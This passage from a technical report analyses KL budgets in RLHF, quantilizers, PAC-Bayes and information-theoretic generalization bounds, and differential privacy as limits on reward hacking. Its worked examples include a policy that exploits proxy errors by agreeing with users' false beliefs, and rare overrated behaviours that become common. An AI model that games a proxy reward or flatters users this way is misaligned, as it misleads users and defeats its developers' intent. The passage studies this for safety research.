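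In the Great Wall example, the proxy never underrates a response, so c = 0. The top 70% of responses are all the corrections and all the agreement, so a 0.7-quantilizer corrects the user 86% of the time. Its true reward is 0.86 and its divergence is 0.36 nats. The policy that is optimal for the proxy at the same divergence has a true reward of only 0.55. But at f = 0.1 the quantilizer always agrees, and the average error rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, which is the most the guarantee allows.

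Carey tested quantilizers on a car-driving task, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three, standard reinforcement learning reached a high proxy reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers did better. But only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and it could be weaker even there because the networks only approximated true quantilizers.

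MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of reference distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. The second problem resembles the per-token one. An agent that samples from the better half of its options at each of 20 decisions can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million. To keep the factor at 2, it would have to rank whole sequences and sample from the better half.

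### Which rare behaviors does training favor?

The figures of 31% and 20% describe the worst policies within a KL cap. Optimizing the proxy under a KL penalty doesn't push the policy toward them unless the proxy favors the behavior. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's average proxy reward, so a response that scores no higher than this average never becomes more likely.

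A behavior can stay rare even when the proxy favors it. Suppose the proxy gives every response that shows the behavior the same reward, and every other response a reward lower by Δ. Maximizing the reward with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the behavior's odds by exp(Δ/β). If β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, a one-in-a-million behavior becomes 148 times as likely, but it still appears in only about 1 in 7,000 responses.

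This is a good reason not to expect arbitrary rare behaviors from RLHF, but it doesn't cover behaviors that the proxy overrates, which are the ones the budget is meant to limit. It also applies only to the optimal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that much of the divergence under PPO and GRPO came from changes that did not raise the reward, so behaviors the proxy doesn't favor could become more common too.

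When the proxy favors a rare behavior, that behavior can abruptly become common as the KL penalty weakens. If the behavior scores 1 higher on the proxy and has a reference probability of one in a million, the optimal policy shows it 2% of the time at β = 0.1, 21% at β = 0.08 and 95% at β = 0.06. Over this range, the policy's divergence from the reference rises from 0.19 to 12.8 nats. A few thousand reference responses would almost certainly not include the behavior, so developers could not use them to predict the β at which it becomes common.

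## Is the KL in a PAC-Bayes bound the same as the KL in RLHF?

No, a PAC-Bayes bound uses the KL divergence between two distributions over models, whereas RLHF penalizes the divergence between two distributions over responses. The PAC-Bayes bound and the limit on proxy error in RLHF look alike because both come from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. But only the PAC-Bayes bound involves a sample size, which divides the divergence.

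### Generalization

A model generalizes if it does about as well on new cases as on the sample used to choose it. For example, suppose developers check a reward model with parameters θ against n = 10,000 comparisons between answers. Its loss on a comparison is 1 if it prefers the answer the rater rejected and 0 otherwise. Its sample loss L̂(θ) is its error rate on the 10,000 comparisons. Its population loss L(θ) is its error rate on all comparisons that could have come from the same source.

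*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) distinguishes between performance on new cases from the same source as the training data and performance on cases from a different source. For example, a model fitted to medical records from sea level might be used in a high-altitude city, where patients have lower blood oxygen levels. The paper's bounds cover only new cases from the same source, and so do the PAC-Bayes bounds below.

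If developers fix one reward model before seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that its population loss is at most 0.012 above its sample loss. If they instead pick the best of M models after seeing the sample, the chosen model's score may be partly luck, so the guarantee must hold for all M models at once. The slack then grows to √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), where n is the sample size and δ is the allowed chance of failure, here 0.05. For 100 models, the slack is 0.019. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes the ln M term to learning which model is best. Neural networks have so many possible settings that this term is usually too large for the bound to be useful, and PAC-Bayes bounds replace it with a KL divergence.

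### The bound

Before seeing the sample, developers choose a distribution P over models, the prior. Afterward they choose another distribution Q, the posterior, and draw a model from it at random. The posterior may depend on the sample in any way and need not come from Bayes' theorem. Write L̂_Q and L_Q for the average sample loss and population loss of models drawn from Q. A bound by David McAllester, who proved the first results of this kind, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior at once:

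L_Q ≤ L̂_Q + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 · ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved a tighter form for n ≥ 8:

kl(L̂_Q ‖ L_Q) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n,

where kl is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities L̂_Q and L_Q. By Pinsker's inequality, L_Q then exceeds L̂_Q by at most the square root of half the right-hand side.

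Alquier proves a version with an extra positive parameter λ, which developers must choose before seeing the sample. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix one model θ. The quantity λ · (L(θ) − L̂(θ)) is a sum of n independent terms, one per comparison, each with a range of λ/n. The exponential of a sum is a product, and independence makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages. Hoeffding's lemma limits each of these averages to exp(λ²/(8n²)), so the average of the whole product is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).
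2. Average this result over models drawn from the prior. Since the prior does not depend on the sample, the order of averaging doesn't matter, and we can average over models first and samples second. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* makes the same swap (2020), for which it assumes a prior that is free of the data.
3. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula with h(θ) = λ · (L(θ) − L̂(θ)). This change of measure replaces the average under P with an average under Q minus KL(Q ‖ P), for all posteriors at once.
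4. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

L_Q ≤ L̂_Q + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Step 3 is the same inequality that bounded proxy error by σ · √(2·KL), but σ now describes how widely a model's sample loss varies around its population loss, rather than how widely the errors vary among responses. Step 1 shows that σ = 1/(2√n) is large enough. This gives √(KL/(2n)), which is the PAC-Bayes slack without the confidence terms. The factor 1/n therefore comes entirely from averaging independent cases.

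### Twenty nats of each kind

A KL divergence of 20 nats allows the same amount of selection in both settings. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, a posterior can always choose one particular model from 485 million that are equally likely under the prior, and a policy can always give one particular response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million samples.

With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes slack at 20 nats is

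√( (20 + 3.0 + 5.3) / 20,000 ) = 0.038.

McAllester's version gives 0.052. If models drawn from the posterior misjudge 25% of the sample on average, their error rate on new comparisons is at most 28.8%. If they make no errors on the sample, Maurer's coin form gives a much tighter bound of 0.28%.

If proxy errors have a range of M, the output limit of M · √(KL/2) is 3.16 · M at 20 nats, which is larger than the range itself and so provides no useful guarantee.

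The difference comes from selecting models in one case and responses in the other. A model's sample loss is an average over 10,000 independent comparisons, so its standard deviation is at most 0.005. With 95% confidence, none of 485 million models has a sample loss more than 0.034 below its population loss. A response's proxy error isn't reduced by averaging, so the most overrated of 485 million responses may be overrated by the full range.

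A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the PAC-Bayes slack to 0.004 but leave the output limit at 3.16 · M. More comparisons can also make the reward model more accurate by averaging out chance variation in raters' choices, but they don't remove a bias the raters share.

In the Great Wall example, a PAC-Bayes bound would not cover the gap between proxy and true reward. At β = 0.5, the policy's mean proxy reward is 1.51 and its mean true reward is 0.43. Suppose the policy came from a posterior 20 nats from its prior, and developers measured its proxy reward on 10,000 similar prompts. Since the proxy reward ranges from 0 to 2, the slack doubles to 0.075. The bound would show that the measured average is close to the average over all such prompts, but both averages would overstate the true reward by about 1.07.

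| | PAC-Bayes bound | KL budget in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions compared | Over models | Over responses to a prompt |
| Starting distribution | Prior, fixed before the sample | Reference policy, chosen for its quality |
| Effect of sample size | Divides the KL by n | None |
| Gap it limits | Between sample and population | Between proxy reward and true reward |
| Limit at 20 nats, as a share of the range | 0.038 (n = 10,000, 95% confidence) | 3.16 |

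The second row needs a qualification, because a prior may depend on earlier data, as *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* notes, as long as that data is separate from the sample in the bound. Developers could therefore build a prior around a pretrained model and compute the bound on a sample the model has never seen. RLHF does not require this separation. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, and argues that researchers have overlooked this choice.

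Twenty nats is also very little for a distribution over neural networks. Alquier considers a small image classifier with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1. Under a uniform prior, selecting one setting of the weights takes 693,000 nats. With 10,000 images, the slack is then 5.9, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. (The tutorial prints 13.58, but its formula gives 5.9.) Alquier credits Dziugaite and Roy with obtaining informative bounds for practical networks in 2017, and says that data-informed priors have been important in improving them.

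### From parameters to outputs

One general inequality connects the two divergences. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that model θ gives response y to prompt x. Averaging over models drawn from the posterior gives an averaged policy,

π_Q(y|x) = E over θ from Q of π_θ(y|x),

and the prior gives π_P in the same way. To sample from π_Q, draw a model from Q and let it respond. Since both averaged policies turn a model into a response by the same random process, the data-processing inequality gives, for every prompt x,

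KL( π_Q(·|x) ‖ π_P(·|x) ) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P).

For example, suppose one model never agrees with a false belief and another agrees 20% of the time. A prior that chooses them equally often gives an averaged policy that agrees 10% of the time. A posterior that always chooses the second model has a parameter KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but its output KL, counting only whether the response agrees, is 0.044 nats.

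The inequality does not hold in reverse. If a network has a weight that doesn't affect its outputs, moving that weight's distribution by ten standard deviations adds 50 nats to the parameter KL and nothing to the output KL. Small changes to many weights also add up. With a normal prior over 7 billion weights, moving the mean of each weight by a thousandth of its standard deviation produces a parameter KL of 3,500 nats, regardless of how much the outputs change.

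Standard RLHF compares one trained network with one reference network. The KL divergence between a distribution that always picks the trained network and one that always picks the reference network is infinite, even if the two networks give nearly identical responses. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore needs some randomness in the choice of model, such as noise added to the weights.

*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) proves that any policy can be written as a mixture of deterministic rules, each of which always gives the same response to the same prompt. This puts policies into PAC-Bayes form, but it can make the KL much larger, because the parameter KL covers the model's behavior on all prompts together, while the output KL in RLHF is an average over prompts. In the simplest such mixture, a rule's responses to different prompts are independent,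 so the parameter KL is the sum of the output KLs on each prompt. If the output KL is 1 nat on each of a million possible prompts, the parameter KL is a million nats.

The inequality also bounds output divergence from the prior's averaged policy, which may not be RLHF's reference policy. Suppose developers save 100 checkpoints during training and use a fresh sample to choose one. As Tang and colleagues note, a uniform prior over the checkpoints gives a parameter KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The chosen checkpoint's output distribution is at most 4.6 nats from the average of the 100 checkpoints, but it could be 50 nats from that of the model before RLHF.

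A cap on the parameter KL therefore also caps the output KL, provided the reference policy is the average of the policies under the prior. But the output KL that developers record during RLHF gives no upper limit on the parameter KL, so they can't use it in a PAC-Bayes bound.

### The Gibbs posterior and its temperature

The resemblance is closest in the two optimal distributions. For a fixed λ, the best posterior for Alquier's bound minimizes

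L̂_Q + KL(Q ‖ P)/λ,

because the other terms don't depend on Q. With the sign reversed, this is the RLHF objective, with models in place of responses, negative sample loss in place of reward and 1/λ in place of β. It has the same kind of solution,

Q(θ) = P(θ) · exp(−λ · L̂(θ)) / Z,

known as the Gibbs posterior. Its temperature is 1/λ. At a high temperature, the posterior stays close to the prior, and at a low one it concentrates on the models with the lowest sample loss.

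The bound determines how the temperature should depend on the amount of data. Its two penalty terms, λ/(8n) and (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ, are smallest in total when

λ = √( 8n · (KL + ln(1/δ)) ).

For a given KL, the best temperature is therefore proportional to 1/√n. With a KL of 20 nats and 10,000 comparisons, the best λ is 1,356 and the slack is 0.034. The slack would be 0.23 at λ = 100 and 0.13 at λ = 10,000.

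In one of Alquier's examples, developers choose among 100 classifiers using 1,000 test cases, and the best classifier gets 26% of the cases wrong. With ln 100 in place of the KL, the bound is tightest at λ = 247. (The tutorial's formula for λ in this example misplaces the logarithm, but its final bound is correct.) With 95% confidence, the Gibbs posterior's error rate is then at most 32.2%. If two classifiers' error rates on the sample differ by one percentage point, the posterior makes the better one 12 times as likely as the other. With 100,000 test cases, λ rises to 2,466 and the same difference makes the better one about 50 billion times as likely. Small differences in a large sample are unlikely to be due to chance, so the posterior can give them more weight.

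Developers don't set β this way. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), for instance, compares coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for their effect on how much a model forgets during training. The RLHF objective doesn't tie β to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so collecting a hundred times as many wouldn't imply a tenfold smaller β.

Choosing the temperature based on results would weaken even a genuine PAC-Bayes bound, because λ has to be fixed before seeing the sample. Alquier lists several values in advance and makes the bound hold for all of them, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ) for k values. In the 20-nat example, a list of ten values spaced by factors of e, from 1 to 8,103, raises the slack from 0.034 to 0.037. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) identifies two published bounds that are incorrect because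 they don't account for optimizing λ.

Sakhi and colleagues criticize a related practice in learning from logged decisions, where researchers start from a generalization bound and then replace a hard-to-compute term with a coefficient they tune by hand. The resulting objective may no longer be an upper bound on the true loss, and minimizing it can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data. The same criticism would apply to a hand-tuned β, even if the KL penalty had come from a bound.

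### How the two get confused

The two KL terms are easy to confuse because PAC-Bayes and RLHF share vocabulary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the reference policy encodes a "distributional prior over reasonable responses". This is correct in the Bayesian reading of RLHF, where the tilted policy is a posterior over responses. But a PAC-Bayes prior is a distribution over models, and the bound's guarantee concerns a sample of data.

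Putting a policy's KL from its reference and the number of comparisons behind its reward model into Maurer's formula does not bound how much the policy's proxy reward overstates its true reward. For 20 nats and 10,000 comparisons, the formula gives 0.038, or 3.8% of the reward range. But the 20 nats measure a change in responses, and the policy's parameter KL could be infinite. The comparisons measure how well the reward model predicts raters' choices between answers like those in the sample, while the trained policy may give very different answers.

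Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, nearly merges the two divergences but doesn't make this calculation. Cao treats human feedback as a channel that carries at most C nats of information per label on average, then uses a PAC-Bayes bound to limit the learner's error. The parameter KL in that bound, averaged over datasets, is at most n · C plus other terms, where n is the number of labels. In discussing related work, Cao describes several other results as compatible ways to control where "the limited information budget is spent", including policy ceilings that grow with the square root of the output KL.

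The two quantities can differ greatly, even though that phrase suggests a single budget. A choice between two answers carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so for 10,000 comparisons the n · C term can be as large as 6,900 nats. Even if the prior's averaged policy were the reference, this would allow an output KL of 6,900 nats, far more than any cap developers use. Capping the output KL would not reduce the parameter KL either.

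Putting Cao's limit of n · C into the PAC-Bayes bound cancels the sample size and leaves a slack of at least √(C/2), or 0.59 when C is ln 2. The output limit for errors with a range of 1, √(KL/2), has the same form, but its KL measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, while C measures how much a label reveals about what people want.

Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF has a separate term for each divergence. The parameter KL appears only in the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The chi-squared term limits the reward model's error, and testing the policy on more prompts does not reduce that term.

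## Does limited information about the proxy limit the exploitation of its noise?

Yes, on average, but noise is only part of the proxy's error. Suppose developers collected new comparisons from the same raters and retrained the reward model. Some responses that the old model overrated would now get ordinary scores, because chance variation in the labels had raised their old scores. This part of the error is noise. Other errors would recur in every retrained model, such as extra points for agreement if most raters like it. A policy exploits noise only if its choice of response depends on which responses got lucky scores, and mutual information measures that dependence.

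### Choosing among noisy scores

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies analysts who decide which result to report after looking at the data. In one of its examples, a researcher measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates most strongly with weight change. That gene's correlation will usually be weaker in a new sample, because it ranked first among 2,000 partly by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

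The same setup describes a policy that chooses among m candidate responses to a prompt. Let sᵢ be the proxy's score for candidate i, and let μᵢ be that candidate's average score over all the proxies that developers might have trained. A selection rule looks at the scores s and picks a candidate T, so the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate is the average of s_T − μ_T. If each candidate's score is sub-Gaussian around its own average with scale σ, then

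expected overestimate ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; s)),

where I(T; s) is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. To compute it, take the KL divergence between the distribution of the scores given that T = i and their usual distribution, and average this over the candidates i, weighted by how often the rule picks each one. If the choice ignores the scores, the mutual information is zero. If the scores fully determine the choice, it equals the entropy of T, which is at most log m.

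The proof applies the change-of-measure bound to one candidate at a time.

1. Learning that the rule picked candidate i changes the likely values of sᵢ. Let Dᵢ be the KL divergence between the distribution of sᵢ given that choice and its usual distribution. The average of sᵢ given the choice then exceeds μᵢ by at most σ · √(2Dᵢ).
2. Average over the candidates, weighted by how often the rule picks them. Since the square root is concave, the expected overestimate is at most σ · √(2D̄), where D̄ is the weighted average of the Dᵢ.
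3. By the data-processing inequality, looking at one score instead of all m can't raise a KL divergence. D̄ is therefore at most I(T; s).

Suppose a rule picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates whose scores have independent, normally distributed noise. Each candidate is equally likely to win, so the mutual information is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and the bound is 3.72σ. The true expected maximum of the noise is 3.24σ. Russo and Zou note that the two values converge as the number of candidates grows.

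A rule that uses less information about the scores exploits less noise. If a rule picks at random from the top 100 of 1,000 candidates, like a 0.1-quantilizer, the mutual information between its choice and the scores is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The bound on its overestimate is 2.15σ, and the actual overestimate is about 1.75σ. True differences in quality also reduce the mutual information. If one of the 1,000 candidates is better than the rest by 6σ, it wins 99.5% of the time, so the choice barely depends on the noise. The mutual information is 0.07 nats, and the bound is 0.37σ.

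The bound can also be much too high. Russo and Zou describe a rule that uses the score of candidate 1 only to decide which of the others to pick. If the scores are independent, the chosen candidate's score does not overestimate its true value on average, yet the mutual information can be as large as log(m−1).

### Learning from n samples

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to learning algorithms that choose among infinitely many models. The candidates are now models, and a model's score is its average loss on n independent samples. If the loss on one sample is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the average has scale σ/√n. The expected gap between population loss and sample loss is therefore at most

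σ · √(2 · I(S; W) / n),

where S is the dataset and W is the model that the algorithm outputs. For losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 samples and 20 nats, this gives 0.032. The PAC-Bayes slack for the same numbers was 0.038, but it held with 95% confidence, whereas this bound limits only the average over datasets.

The mutual information between an algorithm's output and its dataset can be infinite even if the algorithm generalizes well. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution by averaging n measurements. The average is an exact function of continuous data, so its mutual information with the dataset is infinite, although the generalization error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper's bound instead uses the mutual information between the output and each measurement separately.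 With 10,000 one-dimensional measurements, the mutual information between the average and each measurement is only 0.00005 nats.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, imagine pairing each of the n training examples with a second example from the same source that the algorithm never saw. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the output reveals about which example in each pair the algorithm used, to someone who knows both. Each pair contributes at most one bit, so the CMI is at most n · ln 2 nats. An algorithm that reveals a single training example exactly has a CMI of at most 0.69 nats, even if its ordinary mutual information is infinite. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2 · CMI / n), which is 0.012 for this algorithm with 10,000 examples.

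This problem concerns trained weights more than sampled responses, because a finite KL budget keeps the mutual information between the proxy and a sampled response finite.

### From a KL budget to mutual information

Let R be the proxy, drawn at random from those that developers might have trained, and let π_R be the policy that training on R produces. Let π̄ be the average of these policies over R. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can compute the information between the proxy and the policy's choice from the distributions of choices, as the average of KL(π_R ‖ π̄) over R.

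To connect this with the reference policy p, write the log ratio as

log(π_R/p) = log(π_R/π̄) + log(π̄/p).

Averaging over responses from π_R and then over proxies gives

average KL(π_R ‖ p) = I(R; Y) + KL(π̄ ‖ p),

where Y is the sampled response. The last term is correct only if p stays the same when the proxy's noise changes. The average of log(π̄/p) over all the trained policies is then its average under π̄. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the mutual information is at most the average KL from the reference. If every trained policy stays within B nats of the reference policy, then

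expected exploited noise ≤ σ · √(2B).

The policy can be anything within the cap, including one that developers picked from several training runs by looking at the same proxy's scores.

Xu and Raginsky use the same identity, with datasets in place of proxies and models in place of responses. They first consider penalizing the mutual information, but this would require knowing the distribution of the data, so they replace it with the larger average KL from a fixed distribution. The solution is the Gibbs posterior. We can similarly read the KL penalty in RLHF as a computable substitute for a penalty on the mutual information between the proxy and the response.

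The condition on the reference policy rules out some common shortcuts. Suppose developers train a policy to pick the top-scoring response out of 1,000, then use it as the new reference. Its divergence from the reference is now zero, but its responses are still overrated by 3.24σ. Fine-tuning the reference on responses selected by the same reward model causes the same problem. The reward model can still depend on the reference policy. Raters often compare responses that the reference policy generated, which is allowed as long as the imagined redraw keeps that policy and changes only the comparisons.

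The guarantee is also an average over proxies, while developers usually train on only one. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) bounds the probability of a large error instead. The calculation is the same as for the KL divergence needed to make a rare behavior more common, with mutual information in place of the KL budget. A normally distributed score is more than 4σ above its average about 3 times in 100,000. With 1 nat of mutual information, the chosen response's score is that high at most 13% of the time. With 10 nats, the limit is 98%.

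### Two meanings of σ

The σ in this bound describes how much the score of one response varies when developers redraw the proxy. In the change-of-measure bound on proxy error, σ describes how much the error varies across responses under a single proxy.

Either of these two scales can be larger than the other. If every possible proxy overrates the same half of the reference policy's responses by 5 points and has no other errors, the first σ is zero and the second is 2.5. If each proxy instead adds a different random constant to all its scores, the first σ is positive and the second is zero. A policy can't exploit such a constant, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

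Bu and colleagues give an example in which the difference is infinite. Their loss is w + z, where w depends on the output and z on the data. For a fixed w, the loss is normal with standard deviation 1. But w follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the loss has no finite average across outputs. If a proxy's errors had this form, the noise bound would hold with σ = 1, but a policy with almost no KL could still add an enormous error through w.

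### Errors that every proxy shares

If every possible proxy makes the same error, a policy can exploit that error without any information about the noise. In the Great Wall example, suppose all the proxies overrate agreement by 2 points and have no noise. Training on any of them at β = 0.5 produces the same policy, so the mutual information between proxy and response is zero. That policy still adds 0.87 to the average error. As β falls toward zero, the policy approaches always agreeing, and the mutual information remains zero.

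The identity above shows how much of a policy's KL reflects noise. The table applies it to a reference policy that is uniform over 1,000 responses, with independent normal noise of scale σ in the scores. In every row but the second, the policy gives the top-scoring response. In the last two rows, the shared overrating is much larger than the noise.

| Case | KL from reference (nats) | Mutual information | KL of average policy | Limit on exploited noise | Actual exploited noise |
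|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| Equally good, random choice from top 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.15σ | 1.75σ |
| One response truly better by 6σ | 6.91 | 0.07 | 6.84 | 0.37σ | 0.03σ |
| All proxies overrate the same 100 responses | 6.91 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| All proxies overrate the same single response | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |

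The third and fifth rows have almost the same numbers, but the policy finds the best response in one and an overrated response in the other. The mutual information separates noise from what the proxies have in common, but it doesn't show whether what they have in common is truth or error.

The two bounds can be combined. Let τ be the sub-Gaussian scale of the shared error across the reference policy's responses. This error is the same for every proxy, so its average depends only on the average policy π̄, and change of measure limits its increase to τ · √(2 · KL(π̄ ‖ p)). The exploited noise is at most σ · √(2 · I(R; Y)). Under the square roots are the two terms of the identity, which add up to at most B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

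expected added error ≤ √(σ² + τ²) · √(2B).

With B = 8 nats and σ = τ = 1, the limit is 5.66. Halving σ lowers it to 4.47, and removing the noise lowers it to 4. Getting below 4 requires a smaller budget or a smaller shared error.

### Noise and bias in reward models

In the simplest case, people rate each response directly. Suppose 25 raters score each of 1,000 equally good summaries, and individual ratings of a summary have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 25 ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and developers who pick the top-scoring summary will overestimate it by about 1.3 points. With 2,500 raters per summary, the overestimate falls to about 0.13 points. But if every rater gives an extra point to summaries that sound confident, adding raters won't remove that point from the average.

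A reward model trained on comparisons also has both kinds of error. With few labels, chance disagreements among raters can change which features the model rewards. Developers could estimate this noise by training several reward models on separate sets of comparisons and measuring how much their scores for the same response differ. They could do this without the true reward, which they would need to measure the total error. The method would miss any preference the raters share. It would also miss any error the models inherit from a common pretrained network, unless developers used a different pretrained network for each model.

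Whether a rating error counts as noise depends on what would change if the labels were redrawn. If one team of raters happens to dislike bullet points, that dislike is a shared bias when the new labels come from the same team, but noise when they come from a larger pool of raters. Developers who hire new teams can therefore average out errors that more labels from the first team would only reinforce. Fein and colleagues found a preference for flatly stated answers in all five of their reward models, so that preference would probably persist even with new teams.

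Noise also varies among responses. A reward model's scores should be less reliable for responses unlike those in its training data, and a policy often moves toward such responses. Russo and Zou prove a version of their bound for unequal scales, which replaces σ² with its average over the chosen candidates. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally good responses have σ = 1 and the other 10 have σ = 5. One of the 10 gets the highest score about 95% of the time, and the expected overestimate is about 7.7. If developers measured σ on typical responses and used σ = 1 for all 1,000, the bound would wrongly limit the expected overestimate to 3.72. They therefore need to estimate the noise on the trained policy's responses, or use the largest σ of any response.

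Repeated use of one proxy can increase the exploitation of its noise. Russo and Zou describe an analyst with an "information budget" who queries the same data many times, choosing each query after seeing earlier answers. Each answer uses some of the budget, and the amounts add up. If the answers are exact, errors after k queries can grow like √k. Adding suitable random noise to each answer lowers the growth to k^(1/4). For a policy, the KL from a fixed reference already limits the total effect of all the queries. If developers replace the reference after each round of training, they must add the information from every round.

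### KL-regularized sampling and differential privacy

Limiting the influence of each label on the response also limits the mutual information. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record in its data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, which developers usually achieve by adding random noise. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite the result that the output of such an algorithm has at most ε²n/2 nats of mutual information with a dataset of n independent records.

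Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, showed that sampling from the optimal KL-regularized policy can be differentially private without added noise. The policy gives a response y the probability p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If changing one label changes the estimated reward of any response by at most Δ, then exp(r(y)/β) and Z each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/β). The probability of any response therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β), so a sampled response is 2Δ/β-differentially private with respect to the labels.

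For example, let Δ = 0.001, β = 0.1 and n = 10,000. Then ε = 0.02, the mutual information between the labels and a response is at most 2 nats, and the policy can exploit at most 2σ of label noise on average. This limit holds even if the policy is 20 nats from its reference, where the KL budget alone would allow 6.3σ. Most of those 20 nats must come from changes that nearly all sets of labels would produce.

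To bound Δ for RLHF, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features and that raters' choices follow the true reward apart from random noise. They also assume that the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features. The result is

ε = (2 + 2e^(2b)) · k · d / (nβ),

where b limits the size of the reward's coefficients and k is smaller when coverage is better. With b = k = 1, β = 0.1 and a million comparisons, 10 features give ε = 0.0017 and a mutual information of at most 1.4 nats. With 4,000 features, about the width of a 7-billion-parameter model's last layer, ε is 0.67 and the limit is 225,000 nats. A KL cap would then give a far better bound.

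The guarantee also requires the exact optimal policy, or one that gives every response nearly the optimal probability. PPO and GRPO may not produce such a policy. The theorem covers a single sampled response, and for T responses the privacy guarantee weakens to Tε. Raters' labels are then less protected, but the limit on average exploited noise doesn't rise, because it applies to each response separately.

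Differential privacy does not protect against bias that raters share. The privacy calculation holds for any set of labels, including biased ones. If nearly all the raters favor responses that agree with the user, changing one rater's label hardly changes the policy, so the policy can be highly private and still agree with almost every false belief a user states.

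## When is a penalty on a policy a proven generalization bound?

A KL penalty can be part of a proven bound on true reward when developers learn from logged decisions with recorded true rewards and the KL compares distributions over decision rules, as in PAC-Bayes. The remaining errors then come from the limited sample, and the bound covers them. RLHF with a learned reward model also has the reward model's own error, which more samples of the policy's behavior don't reduce.

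### Learning from logged decisions

Suppose a streaming service recommends one show per visit and logs the context (what it knew about the visitor), the action (the show it recommended), the probability of choosing that show, and the reward, which is 1 if the visitor watched to the end and 0 otherwise. The policy that chose the shows is the logging policy, π₀. The service wants to use the log to find a better policy, π, without first trying it on visitors. This is an offline contextual bandit problem.

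The log shows the reward only for the show that the service recommended, and it mostly contains shows that the logging policy favored. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each reward by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), so a record counts double if the new policy would choose its action twice as often. If π₀ gives every action some probability, the weighted average is correct in expectation, because π₀ cancels:

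E over a from π₀ of r(a) · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) = E over a from π of r(a).

The estimate is unreliable for actions that the logging policy rarely takes. Suppose the logging policy recommends a certain documentary 1% of the time, half its viewers finish it, and the new policy always recommends it. Among 10,000 records, about 100 involve the documentary, and each has a weight of 100. The estimate averages 0.5, the correct value, but its standard deviation is 0.07, compared with 0.005 if the service had shown the documentary to all 10,000 visitors. If the logging policy recommends the documentary only 1 time in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the log contains no record of it, in which case the estimate is zero. If the log contains two such records and both visitors finished, the estimate is 2, although no reward exceeds 1. A policy that maximizes the estimate will tend to pick actions whose few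 records happen to show high rewards.

A common remedy, clipping, replaces π₀(a|x) in the denominator with a small constant τ whenever π₀(a|x) is below τ, so no weight can exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.05, the documentary's weight falls from 100 to 20 and the standard deviation to 0.014, but the estimate now averages 0.1 instead of 0.5. Because rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate on average, which makes the bias cautious.

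### The logging policy as prior

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, turned this estimate into a PAC-Bayes bound. They treat a policy as a distribution Q over decision rules, each of which maps every context to one action. For each rule and record, they define a loss of

1 − τ · r / max(π₀(a|x), τ)

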